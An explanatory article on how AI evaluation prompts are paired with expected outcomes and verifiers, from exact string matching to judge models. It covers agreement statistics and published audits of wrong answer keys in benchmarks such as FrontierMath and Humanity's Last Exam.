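# Verifiable outcomes for AI evaluation prompts, from exact string matching to judge models

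## What an expected outcome and a verifier are

In an automated evaluation, an evaluator gives an AI model a set of prompts, collects the responses and has a computer mark which of them are correct. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, defines the term as an evaluation whose scoring involves no direct human judgement of correctness for individual test items. The network values the method for its scale and its consistency across models. People still do much of the work beforehand, when they write down what a correct response must contain and choose a way to check for it.

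In *Writing effective tools for agents*, a September 2025 guide for engineers who build and test software tools for AI agents, Anthropic writes, "Each evaluation prompt should be paired with a verifiable response or outcome." According to the guide, the verifier can be as simple as an exact string comparison or as advanced as a call to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to judge the response. Anthropic also warns against verifiers so strict that they reject correct responses over formatting, punctuation or a valid alternative phrasing.

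### The parts of an evaluation item

*Standard Scorers*, part of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's (UK AISI) evaluation software Inspect, gives an example of a minimal item. The prompt is "What is the capital of France?", the expected outcome is "Paris", and the verifier checks whether the model's response ends with the expected outcome. The verifier returns a verdict of correct or incorrect, and the software combines the verdicts on all items into a score. This is usually accuracy, the share of responses that the verifier accepted. Accuracy equals the share of responses that are correct only if the verifier makes no errors or its errors cancel out.

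An expected outcome can take forms other than an exact string. UK AISI gives its judge model (a language model that returns the verdict on another model's response) a criterion, such as "The answer should name Paris as the capital of France." For an agent, a model that uses tools over many steps, the expected outcome is often an end state, meaning the condition of files, databases or applications after the agent has finished. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that books flights. The agent may report that it has booked the flight, but the verifier should check the database for a reservation. For other items, the expected outcome is a test result or a rubric, which is a list of separately checkable criteria.

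Sometimes the verifier fails to reach a verdict. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* distinguishes a scoring error, in which the marking procedure breaks down, from an unscored result, in which the procedure runs but produces no verdict. A response in the wrong format counts as incorrect and stays in the denominator of the score. If a judge model replies without a readable grade, however, Inspect leaves the item unscored because the judge caused the failure.

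The vocabulary is not settled. Anthropic uses "verifier" in one guide and "grader" in the other for the same part, which UK AISI calls a "scorer". Anthropic also reserves "outcome" for the end state, whereas an expected outcome in the wider sense can be a word or a number. NIST, the US standards agency, asks readers of its January 2026 draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which further terms the field should define or standardise.

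### Membership in a set of correct answers

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) state the verifier's problem in set notation. A model F receives a question Q and generates a response R = F(Q). The response belongs to S, the set of all possible outputs of finite length. The correct answers to Q form a subset of S, written A_Q. The verifier must decide whether R is in A_Q.

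If A_Q has a single member, string comparison is enough. Most questions of interest have many correct answers. A mathematical quantity has infinitely many equivalent expressions, though a verifier can often use the rules of algebra to recognise them. An answer in ordinary language has too many paraphrases to list efficiently. However large A_Q is, a verifier is easy to write when a short rule separates A_Q from everything else. For example, Chandak and colleagues give the task "Generate an odd number", which has infinitely many correct answers, but the verifier only needs to check the remainder after division by two.

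Multiple-choice tests avoid the problem by listing one correct answer among several wrong ones and accepting only that option. Chandak and colleagues object that this changes the task from generating an answer to distinguishing the correct one from the others, which a model can sometimes do without seeing the question.

When the response is free-form and no short rule can check it, a judge model can grade it in two ways. It can assess the response directly against the question by deciding whether R ∈ A_Q, which takes roughly the knowledge needed to answer the question. Or, in answer matching, the evaluator supplies a reference answer a, and the judge decides only whether R is equivalent to a in the context of Q. Answer matching is often easier for the judge, which may only have to convert a unit or recognise a paraphrase.

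Answer matching also checks something narrower than membership in A_Q, because a response can be correct and still differ in substance from the reference answer. For example, a prompt might ask for any graph (a set of points joined by lines) that contains a cycle. A program can quickly search the response for a cycle. Comparing the response with a reference graph is generally a harder computation, and it would reject most correct responses because countless different graphs contain a cycle.

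The formulation assumes that A_Q has a definite boundary, as it does for a mathematical problem. For a request to summarise a document, two competent readers may disagree about which responses belong in A_Q, so the evaluator has to write down what counts as a good response before any verifier can check it.

### One answer under four verifiers

For example, a prompt might contain a shop's order records and the question "What share of orders did customers return?" The expected outcome is 12.5%. Four verifiers mark five responses.

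The exact match accepts only the string "12.5%". The normalised match first removes spaces and trailing zeros and rewrites "per cent" as "%". The numeric verifier reads the digits and converts percentages to proportions, so 12.5% becomes 0.125. It accepts a relative error of up to 1%, the limit Chandak and colleagues set for their human graders. The judge model receives the prompt and the expected outcome and checks whether the response matches that outcome in meaning. Its column shows the verdict a careful reader would give, and an actual judge model's verdict may differ.

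| Response | Exact match | Normalised match | Numeric, within 1% | Judge model | What in the prompt could change the right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "12.5%" | accept | accept | accept | accept | Nothing, if the prompt fits the expected outcome |
| "12.50 per cent" | reject | accept | accept | accept | A fixed format, such as one decimal place and a % sign |
| "one in eight" | reject | reject | reject | accept | An instruction to answer as a percentage |
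| "0.125" | reject | reject | accept | accept | An instruction to give the number of per cent without a sign |
| "about 12%" | reject | reject | reject | reject | A request for a rough figure or a whole number |

"One in eight" is exactly right, but all three rule-based verifiers reject it. The numeric one would need a parser for number words to accept it. "0.125" is exactly right as a proportion, but if the prompt asked for a percentage without the sign, it means 0.125% and is wrong by a factor of a hundred. Inspect's numeric comparison strips currency symbols and thousands separators but keeps the percent sign because, as UK AISI's *inspect_ai.scorer* explains, 60% could mean 60 or 0.6. UK AISI's remedy is to list every acceptable form as an expected outcome. If an evaluator lists "12.5%", "0.125" and "one in eight", the list covers a little more of A_Q, and a plain string comparison accepts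 all three.

"About 12%" differs from 12.5% by 0.5 percentage points, a relative error of 4%. A tolerance of 5% would accept it, along with every other figure from 11.875% to 13.125%. If the prompt had asked for a whole number, the evaluator would also have to choose a rounding rule, because 12.5 is halfway between 12 and 13. The rule commonly taught in schools gives 13, while Python's built-in rounding function gives 12. Tolerances can also be too tight. Anthropic describes a benchmark that penalised the answer 96.12 because the answer key had 96.124991…, a difference of about 0.005%.

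A verifier's name is a poor guide to its behaviour. NVIDIA's evaluation software has a function called "exact_match" that lowercases the text and strips whitespace, punctuation and articles, so that "  Paris.  " matches "paris". This is actually a normalised match, which does no harm with city names but might with numbers. If such a function deletes all punctuation, including decimal points and percent signs, "12.5%" and "125" become the same string, and the verifier accepts an answer ten times too large.

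The evaluator can remove most of the disagreement in the table by changing the prompt. Adding "Give the share as a percentage to one decimal place, with a % sign" reduces A_Q to one string, so exact match suffices. But a model that gets the arithmetic right and the format wrong then fails, so the score measures how well the model follows the format as well as how well it counts returned orders. Anthropic says a test is fair only if the task description makes clear everything the grader checks.

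### False acceptances and false rejections

A verifier can make two kinds of error. A false acceptance is a wrong response that the verifier marks correct, such as "125" under the careless normaliser. A false rejection is a correct response that it marks wrong, such as "one in eight" under the numeric verifier. To count these errors, an evaluator needs a sample of responses that people have also marked. The following invented counts treat the human marks as correct.

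| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response is correct | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Response is wrong | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| Total | 58 | 42 | 100 |

The table contains 4 false acceptances and 6 false rejections. Three rates summarise them:

- Precision is the share of accepted responses that are correct: 54 of 58, or 93%.
- Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of correct responses that the verifier accepts: 54 of 60, or 90%.
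- Specificity is the share of wrong responses that the verifier rejects: 36 of 40, or 90%.

The reported accuracy is 58%, and the true accuracy is 60%. The two kinds of error largely offset each other, so the reported accuracy can be close to the true value even when ten verdicts in a hundred are wrong.

Precision depends on the model under test as well as on the verifier. If a weak model answers only 10 of 100 questions correctly, the same verifier, with recall and specificity still at 90%, accepts 9 of the 10 correct responses and 9 of the 90 wrong ones. Precision falls to 50%, and the reported accuracy is 18%, nearly double the true 10%. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that precision measured on a strong model's responses will hold for a weak one.

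The two errors also have different consequences when evaluators chain verifiers together. Inspect offers a cascade, which runs verifiers that need little compute first and calls a more compute-intensive judge model only on responses they did not accept. The judge can correct a false rejection by a string comparison, but not a false acceptance, because accepted responses never reach it. UK AISI states that the cascade assumes the early stages produce no false positives, and that the evaluator must ensure this.

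### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of a verifier's quality is raw agreement, the share of responses on which it and the human graders return the same verdict. In the table above, that is 54 + 36, or 90 in 100. Raw agreement can be high even if the verifier never catches a wrong answer. If 90% of a model's responses are correct, a judge model that accepts every response also reaches 90% agreement, with a recall of 100% and a specificity of zero.

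Chance-corrected agreement subtracts the agreement that two graders would reach by chance, given how often each of them says "correct". Two common measures, Cohen's kappa and Scott's pi, share one form:

(P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

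The measures differ in P_e. Cohen's kappa uses each grader's own marking rate. People mark 90% of the responses correct and the indiscriminate judge marks 100%, so by chance they would agree on "correct" with probability 0.9 × 1 and on "wrong" with probability 0.1 × 0. P_e is 0.9, the same as P_o, so kappa is 0. Scott's pi assumes that both graders share one marking rate, estimated as the average of their two rates, here 0.95. P_e is then 0.95² + 0.05², or 0.905, and pi is (0.9 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), about −0.05. For the verifier with 54 and 36 agreements, kappa and pi are both about 0.79. Raw agreement is 90% for both the verifier and the indiscriminate judge, so it doesn't show the difference between them.

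Chandak and colleagues describe a second way that raw agreement overstates a grader's ability. Suppose a grader can properly mark only 60% of responses and guesses on the rest. With two possible verdicts, half of its guesses will be right, so raw agreement rises to 80%.

They prefer pi to kappa because kappa, at a fixed level of observed agreement, rises as the judge's marking rate moves away from the human one. This holds when the average of the two rates stays the same, because Scott's P_e exceeds Cohen's by half the square of the gap between the rates. A judge that is too lenient or too harsh overall therefore gets a higher kappa but not a higher pi. The difference between kappa and pi is often small. In the example, kappa is 0 and pi is −0.05.

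The choice between raw and chance-corrected agreement has larger effects. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) compared thirteen judge models with human graders on trivia questions. It found that judges with more than 90% raw agreement could still give scores over 10 points away from the human ones. When Scott's pi, which corrects for chance agreement, was above 0.8, the scores still differed by up to about 5 points.

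### Which verifier to prefer

Evaluators take four positions on which verifier to use. Some favour exact matching and fixed rules, and would constrain the answer enough for a string or numeric comparison to check it, because such verifiers take little compute, give reproducible results and are easy to debug. Others would execute the answer or inspect the end state an agent leaves, and ignore the wording of the response. Chandak and colleagues argue for letting the model answer freely and having a judge model compare the response with a reference answer. For tasks without a single reference answer, such as a summary or medical advice, others would have a judge model check the response against a rubric, which is a list of written criteria.

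## How expected outcomes are written, and what a wrong one costs

If an expected outcome is wrong, even a verifier that compares responses to it perfectly returns the wrong verdict. So authors try to make the correct answer unambiguous and easy to check before they choose a verifier.

### Prompts with checkable answers

In the simplest design, the expected outcome is one short fact. SimpleQA, which OpenAI published in 2024, consists of brief factual questions, each of which had to have a single answer that nobody would dispute and that would not change over time. "Where was Marie Curie born?" would fail the first requirement, because Warsaw, Poland and the Russian Empire are all defensible answers. Asking "In which city" leaves only Warsaw. "Who is the prime minister of Italy?" would fail the second, since the answer key goes out of date, but the author can fix this by adding a date to the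 question. Some errors still got into SimpleQA. In 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind released SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned set of 1,000 questions, after removing duplicates, balancing the topics and checking the answers against sources again.

Short facts are often easy to look up, but BrowseComp, an OpenAI benchmark for agents that search the web, asks for ones that take a long search to find. Anthropic describes the benchmark's questions as "designed to be easy to verify but hard to solve". An author can write such a question by starting from a fact, such as the title of an academic paper, and describing it through several clues that each fit thousands of papers. Finding the title may take hours, but checking a proposed one takes a single comparison. The author knows the chosen title fits all the clues, but can't search the whole web to rule out others. If a model finds another title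 that fits, the verifier rejects a correct answer.

Some requests have no single correct response but include a condition that a short program can test. IFEval, which Google researchers published in 2023, gives models instructions such as a minimum word count or a keyword to use a certain number of times. The expected outcome is the condition itself, which many different texts can meet. IFEval had only about 25 kinds of instruction, so developers could train their models on them. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI released IFBench, with 58 new kinds, to test whether models also follow precise instructions they were not trained on. Whoever writes such an item still has to settle small definitions, such as whether "well-known" counts as one word or two, because that can decide whether a response near the limit passes. The program checks only the condition, so a response that repeats one word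 400 times meets a 400-word minimum.

Mathematicians usually prove statements, and checking a proof written in ordinary prose takes an expert. FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard and mostly unpublished problems, avoids this because it requires answers that a computer can check. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, by the research institute Epoch AI, the model submits a short Python function that takes no inputs and returns the answer within 30 seconds. The answer is often a whole number or a symbolic expression, and the prompt states which type the function must return.

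The author has to turn a mathematical idea into a question with such an answer. For example, to test whether a model understands which numbers are sums of two squares, the author could ask how many ways 65 can be written as the sum of two positive squares, instead of asking for a proof. The answer is 2, because 65 = 1 + 64 = 16 + 49. A model could guess 2, so a better question would have a large answer. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* mentions a public problem whose original wording had the answer 281,718,171,540. A model is unlikely to guess that number, though it might still reach it from a pattern it noticed but did not prove.

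A verifier can work even when nobody knows the answer. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a separate collection of problems that mathematicians have seriously tried and failed to solve. Epoch includes a problem only if a program can verify a solution, so that people don't have to read each AI-generated proof. The expected outcome is then a property the submitted object must have, as with the graph that must contain a cycle.

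### Anthropic's tests of a good item

In January 2026 Anthropic published advice on writing evaluation tasks for agents, including tests that an author can apply before running any model. Two experts in the field should independently reach the same verdict on a response, and both should be able to pass the task themselves. The prompt should state everything the verifier checks. The author should also write a reference solution, a known working output, and confirm that it passes. This proves that the task is solvable and that the verifier accepts at least one correct response.

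Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical tasks that agents carry out on the command line, provided an example of an unstated requirement. Some prompts could ask the agent to write a script without giving a file path, while the tests looked for the script at one particular path. An agent that saved a working script elsewhere would fail despite following the prompt.

METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, found a different fault in several of its own tasks. The prompts asked agents to optimise until they reached a stated score, but the grading required them to exceed it. Anthropic reports that this penalised models such as Claude for following the instructions, while models that ignored the stated goal scored better. Anthropic develops Claude, so it has an interest in this account. If the account is right, the fault systematically favoured one kind of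 model and could have changed the models' ranking.

A reference solution catches one of these faults better than the other. In the METR tasks, a solution that stopped exactly at the stated score would have failed, exposing the mismatch. A Terminal-Bench task author already knows which path the tests use and would probably save the reference script there, so the reference solution would pass and the fault would remain. An expert who has seen only the prompt is more likely to find it. Neither check shows whether the verifier rejects wrong responses, so an author also needs to try some responses that should fail.

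According to Anthropic, a task that a frontier model fails on every one of many attempts, such as 100, is more often broken than too hard. On CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of published research, Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 first scored 42%. An Anthropic researcher then found ambiguous instructions, tasks with random elements that nobody could reproduce exactly, and the numeric comparison that rejected 96.12. After Anthropic fixed these faults and gave the model a less restrictive set of tools, it scored 95%. The 53-point rise reflects both changes.

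Authors who want outcomes that are easy to check may also write tasks that are too simple. Anthropic's guide to building tools gives "Search the payment logs for purchase_complete and customer_id=9182" as a weak task. In the stronger version, a customer reports three charges for one purchase, and the agent must find the relevant log entries and determine whether the same problem affected anyone else. An author can still write down the expected entries and customers, but only after investigating the logs. In another strong task, the agent must propose an offer that might persuade a customer not to cancel. Experts could easily disagree about the best offer, so the author needs a rubric rather than a single answer.

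The set of items also needs checking as a whole. Anthropic found this when it tested whether Claude searched the web at the right times. If every item calls for a search, a model that always searches gets full marks, so Anthropic included both questions that need a search, such as the weather, and questions the model should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple.

### Errors in FrontierMath

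Even careful authors make mistakes, and nobody knows how many until someone checks the items again. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that the error rate was estimated at 7% of problems at the original release, counting fatal ambiguities in the problem statement and faults in the answer key or verification script. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of problems, and that people would check the flags before Epoch changed any scores.

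Epoch AI published the corrected version on 12 June 2026 and said it had addressed errors in 42% of problems. The original benchmark had 350 problems, with 300 in Tiers 1–3 and 50 harder ones in Tier 4. Epoch AI corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in Tiers 1–3, and corrected 12 and removed 7 in Tier 4. Those changes affected 147 problems and left 338 in the benchmark. The 42% includes other faults, such as errors in problem statements, as well as errors in answer keys. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the faults "small but critical errors".

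Earlier corrections show how such errors affected particular models. In January 2026 Epoch AI found faults in two Tier 4 problems. One had a faulty grader, and when Epoch regraded the old responses, it found that five model configurations had solved the problem. The other had a faulty problem statement, so Epoch reran the stronger models on a corrected version, and two solved it. The private part of Tier 4 then had 48 problems, so each was worth about 2 percentage points. Several models had also correctly solved the public problem with the 12-digit answer as it was written, but the author had meant to set a different problem.

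Epoch keeps most of the problems private to stop models from learning the answers, so few outsiders can check them for mistakes. But mistakes in public problems can go unreported too. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* points out that the first public example contained a formula that made no sense, which apparently nobody had reported before. The problem's author confirmed the mistake, and Epoch's website now has a corrected version.

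### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

Outsiders have had more opportunity to audit Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), because its makers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, released 2,500 questions publicly. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) say in *Humanity's Last Exam* that each question has a known solution that is "unambiguous and easily verifiable". Before submission, the organisers tested each question on leading language models and rejected any that the models answered correctly. Graduate-level reviewers then gave feedback, and the organisers and expert reviewers approved the final set. After release, the organisers invited the public to report problems.

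The rule that models must fail each question makes the set harder, but it also raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose authors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and the models can answer 80% of the 950 sound ones. The organisers reject the 760 sound questions that the models answer and keep the other 190. They also keep all 50 faulty questions, because a model that answers one correctly appears to have failed. Wrong keys rise from 5% of submissions to 21% of the questions kept (50 of 240), and human reviewers then have to find them.

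In July 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for reading scientific literature, reported an audit of the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The company used its own literature-search agent together with independent experts, as Ríos (2025) explains in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*. Published research directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the benchmark's original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that it had vetted.

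By September 2025 the HLE paper had been revised in response. It reports an internal check of a health-focused subset, which found a disagreement rate of 18%. The rate rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure, when a single dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. Some of the gap between the two audits therefore comes from how much disagreement each required before counting an answer as wrong.

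In physics, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 text-only HLE questions that require an exact answer and found that 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically impossible. The researchers reported these to the organisers. They dropped other questions because more than one answer was defensible. One of these is about metal fatigue, and its answer depends on the maximum number of load cycles the solver assumes. The reference answer assumes 10 million, but 1 million is equally standard, so a model that reasons correctly from 1 million is marked wrong.

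The most extensive review, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), came from Alibaba, which develops the Qwen language models. It covered all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each problem, answer and written solution, while several models attempted the question eight times. Internal reviewers then weighed this evidence and approved 668 questions without changes. For questions that looked repairable, two independent expert teams proposed corrections, and a final group of experts chose between them or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised questions and left 689 whose validity the researchers could not establish.

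The share of HLE's answers that were right may be higher than the 27% in these counts, because a question could need revision for a fault in its written solution even if its final answer was correct. The team attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, so some questions in other fields stayed uncertain because nobody had a reliable way to settle them.

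The effect on scores is more informative. Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the revised benchmark, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose original problem or answer had been wrong. If the whole gain came from those questions, they would make up about 18% to 33% of the benchmark (7 ÷ 40 and 10 ÷ 30). This rough estimate is in the same range as those from the other audits. However, reviewers used models' attempts to help decide which items were faulty, which could have drawn their attention to answer keys that differed from the models' answers. Experts made the final decisions, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

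A smaller evaluator can look for wrong answer keys without much work by checking the questions that nearly every model gets wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models on statistics exams with 73 multiple-choice questions. It flagged every question that at most one model answered correctly, then checked those questions against the original exam materials. Two had wrong keys, both in a high-school exam with 25 multiple-choice questions. The other flagged questions were hard, depended on images or referred to other questions that the models couldn't see.

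This method misses a wrong key if several models choose the same wrong option as the key, because the question then doesn't look suspicious. An evaluator who checks only failures will therefore find correct answers that the key rejected but miss wrong answers that it accepted, so the corrections can only raise scores. Checking a random sample of accepted responses as well would reveal some of those wrong answers.

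### How wrong keys change a score

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, 50 of which have wrong keys, and a model answers 96% of the items correctly. Assume that the model is equally accurate on items with right and wrong keys, and that none of its answers match a wrong key.

On the 950 items with correct answer keys, the model gives 912 correct answers and 38 wrong ones. On the 50 items with wrong keys, it gives 48 correct answers and 2 wrong ones, and the verifier rejects all 50. The model therefore scores 912 out of 1,000, or 91.2%. Of the 88 recorded failures, 48, or more than half, are correct answers rejected because the key was wrong.

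The same 50 wrong keys matter much less for a weaker model:

| Model's true accuracy | Reported score | Recorded failures | Correct answers among them | Share of failures caused by the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 525 | 25 | 5% |
| 80% | 76.0% | 240 | 40 | 17% |
| 96% | 91.2% | 88 | 48 | 55% |
| 100% | 95.0% | 50 | 50 | 100% |

If p is the model's true accuracy and k is the share of wrong keys, the reported score is p(1 − k), and the share of recorded failures caused by wrong keys is pk / (1 − p + pk). As p approaches 1, wrong keys cause nearly all the remaining failures. If 5% of the keys are wrong, for example, scores level off near 95% because correct answers to those items are marked wrong, and an evaluator might mistakenly conclude that the items are extremely hard.

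The assumption of equal accuracy may not hold, because authors probably make more mistakes on difficult questions. Suppose the model still answers 96% of the items with correct keys correctly, but only 60% of the items with wrong keys. The reported score stays at 91.2%, because the verifier rejects every answer to those 50 items. But only 30 of the 88 recorded failures are correct answers, and the model's true accuracy is 94.2%.

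Wrong answer keys distort comparisons between models less than they distort the scores themselves. If wrong keys affect every model equally, the formula multiplies all scores by the same number and the ranking does not change. Epoch AI found roughly this pattern on the corrected FrontierMath, where all models scored higher and the rankings were similar. Wrong keys do shrink the gaps between models slightly, and they can change a close ranking if one model is good at the subjects where the errors are concentrated.

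Wrong keys can also raise a model's score. In a multiple-choice test, a model gets the point if it makes the same mistake as the author or has memorised the answer key. If 50 of 1,000 keys are wrong, a score above 95% means that at least one of the model's answers matched a wrong key. An evaluator who sees such a score should check whether the test leaked into the model's training data.

Errors in the answer key are also easier to find with a better model. In the example, reviewing 100 recorded failures from the model with 50% accuracy would turn up about 5 correct answers. Reviewing all 88 recorded failures from the model with 96% accuracy would turn up 48.

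## The case for exact matching and fixed rules

Once an item has a clear prompt and a correct expected outcome, the simplest verifier is a short program that compares text or numbers by fixed rules. It gives the same response the same verdict every time, and an engineer who disagrees with a verdict can find the line of code that produced it. Anthropic recommends using these deterministic graders where possible, judge models where a task needs their flexibility, and human graders sparingly, as an extra check.

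Anthropic's developer page *Define success criteria and build evaluations* gives a similar order of preference. It ranks grading by code first, as the fastest and most reliable method. It advises developers to test a judge model's reliability before using it at scale, and to avoid human grading if possible because it is slow and expensive.

### Cost, scale and reproducibility

Albert (2024) points out in *Building evals*, a tutorial for Anthropic's customers, that a team usually writes the prompts and expected outcomes once but has to grade the responses every time it runs the evaluation. A team that tries 50 versions of a product on 1,000 items needs 50,000 verdicts. A computer can make that many string comparisons in under a second, while a person who spends a minute on each response would need more than 800 hours. Albert calls code "by far the best grading method" if the team can design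 an evaluation that allows it.

Anthropic also advises developers to prefer many questions with slightly less accurate automated grading over a few that people grade carefully. More questions reduce random error but not the verifier's bias. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 70%. With 100 questions and perfect human grading, the score has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points from the choice of questions. With 2,500 questions, the standard error is about 0.9 points. If the rules reject 3% of correct responses, the expected score on the larger test is 67.9%, so its score will usually be closer to the truth than the smaller test's. If they reject 14%, the expected score is 60.2%, and the small hand-graded test is the better choice.

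Rules also make it easy to re-mark old responses. During the experiments for *Task presentation and execution paths shape LLM mathematical performance* (2026), researchers extended their verifier to read ratios and numbers with grouped digits. They later re-marked all 804 stored responses uniformly, and no verdict changed.

### Exact match and word overlap

Many of today's rules go back to reading comprehension tests. In *SQuAD* (2016), a model reads a Wikipedia passage and answers a question with a phrase from it. Each question used for scoring has at least three reference answers, written by different people. The exact-match score is the share of responses that match one of these answers, ignoring punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the".

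SQuAD's other measure, F1, gives partial credit for shared words. It combines the share of the response's words that appear in the reference answer with the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the response. For example, the reference answer might be "movement of the monsoon trough" and the response "monsoon trough". Without the article, the reference has four words and the response has two, both of which appear in the reference. The two shares are 1 and 0.5, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

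2 × 1 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67

Exact match gives the same response a score of 0. F1 seems fairer here, but it ignores what the words mean. If the reference answer is "guilty" and the response is "not guilty", F1 is also 0.67.

The researchers estimated human performance by treating one person's answer to each question as the response and the other people's answers as references. People scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1. Most of their disagreements were about whether to include inessential words, as in the monsoon example. A model that answered as well as these people would therefore still lose 23 points under exact match.

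*Quasar* (2017), which used the same two measures for questions with free-form answers, reports that human testers lost marks for entering "0" instead of "zero". It suggests that comparisons between systems might still be meaningful despite this. That would be true if every system lost about the same share of its correct answers in this way.

Exact match works best when the prompt allows only a few labels. Anthropic's documentation gives the example of classifying tweets as positive, negative, neutral or mixed. The prompt tells the model to output only the label, and the verifier removes surrounding spaces and ignores capitalization. It doesn't remove punctuation, so it would reject "Negative." because of the full stop.

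### From strings to algebra

Mathematical answers need more elaborate rules. *Math-Verify*, an open-source library from Hugging Face, extracts the final answer from the response, converts it to a standard form and compares it with the reference answer.

To extract an answer, the library searches the response with a series of text patterns, from the most specific to the most general. If a pattern matches in several places, the library tries the last match first, which makes sense because models usually put the answer at the end. It keeps the first match it can convert into a mathematical expression. Many models write mathematics in LaTeX, a typesetting language. The library's LaTeX extractor only finds expressions inside markers such as dollar signs, so it extracts nothing from a bare "x = 1".

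The library then repairs common formatting errors and converts the answer into an expression in SymPy, a Python library for algebra. It rewrites 10% as 0.1 and 10 cm as 10. Dropping the unit helps if the prompt asked for centimetres and the reference answer is a bare number. But a rule that drops every unit would also turn "10 m" into 10 and accept a length a hundred times too large.

The comparison begins with strings, because they take the least work, and moves on to numbers and algebra if the strings differ. These pairs show what the later checks can recognise:

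| Expected outcome | Response | What establishes the match |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | b + a | SymPy treats the two sums as the same expression |
| 1/3 | 0.333333 | The numbers agree to the chosen precision |
| (a + 5)(b + 2) | ab + 2a + 5b + 10 | Subtracting one from the other and simplifying leaves zero |
| {1, 2, 3, 4} | {1, 3} ∪ {2, 4} | The two sets have the same members |
| a < 2 | 2 > a | Turning the inequality around gives the same statement |

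Simplifying a complicated difference can take a long time, so these programs need a time limit. CAMEL-AI's *camel.verifiers.math verifier*, which builds on Math-Verify, stops after 30 seconds by default and rounds decimals to six places.

An answer can be equivalent to the reference answer and still be incorrect. For example, a model asked to solve an inequality could copy it from the prompt, and the copy would be equivalent to the solution. Math-Verify therefore rejects "1 < x < 2" when the reference answer is the interval (1, 2), but it accepts the interval when the reference answer is the inequality. Hugging Face intended this asymmetry.

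### Tests on real responses

In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025, later revised), Huang, Zeng and colleagues measured how often such rules are right. They took 1,000 questions from each of four collections of mathematics problems and generated two responses to each question, for a total of 8,000 examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled each response correct or incorrect by comparing it with the reference answer.

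The researchers checked these labels on 1,000 examples, 200 from each of the four mathematics collections and 200 from a general-science collection. Two classmates independently marked the examples using the same instructions as GPT-4o. Cohen's kappa between GPT-4o and the classmates averaged 0.93, where 1 means perfect agreement. This is good evidence that GPT-4o compared answers as a careful reader would, but the classmates used the same reference answers, so their agreement with GPT-4o isn't evidence that those references were right.

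Huang and colleagues then ran three rule-based verifiers on the responses from one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The table shows recall, the share of correct responses that each verifier accepted.

| Verifier | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Average of the four | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL, mainly string matching | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 86% | 35% |
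| Qwen-Math, with algebra | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 92% | 58% |
| Math-Verify, with algebra | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 93% | 47% |

Precision, the share of accepted responses that were correct, was above 99% in every test except Math-Verify's on Skywork-OR1 (98.8%) and general science (98%). This is the best evidence for fixed rules, because it means that when one of these verifiers accepts a mathematical answer, the answer almost certainly agrees with the reference.

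The paper's headline recall of 86% is the average for VERL, the simplest of the three verifiers. The verifiers that use algebra rejected about 7% or 8% of correct mathematical responses, compared with 14% for VERL. Even the best verifier rejected 42% of correct responses in the general science collection, which includes physics and finance and has more varied answers.

Some of the rejected answers were correct but written differently from the reference answer. For a question about an angle, the reference answer was π/4 and the model answered 45°. Another question asked for the number of points where the diagonals of an n-sided polygon cross. The reference answer was the number of ways to choose 4 of the n corners, and the model wrote the same number as n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24.

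Recall also fell as the answering models got stronger. Math-Verify's recall averaged 92% on responses from two reasoning models, which write out long chains of working, and was higher on those from two weaker models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to stronger models solving harder problems, whose answers are more complicated to compare. With only four models, it's unclear whether the drop comes from the models' ability or from the way reasoning models write their answers.

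If recall falls as ability rises, rules can rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose a weaker model answers 70% of questions correctly and the verifier accepts 97% of its correct responses, while a stronger model answers 73% correctly and the verifier accepts 92% of them. If the verifier accepts no wrong answers, the weaker model scores 67.9% and the stronger one 67.2%.

Other tests also found that rules rarely accept wrong answers and often reject correct ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, cites a rule-based verifier that made 10.4% false rejections and no false acceptances on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. It also cites an audit in which 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. That percentage isn't comparable with recall, because it leaves out the correct responses that the verifier accepted.

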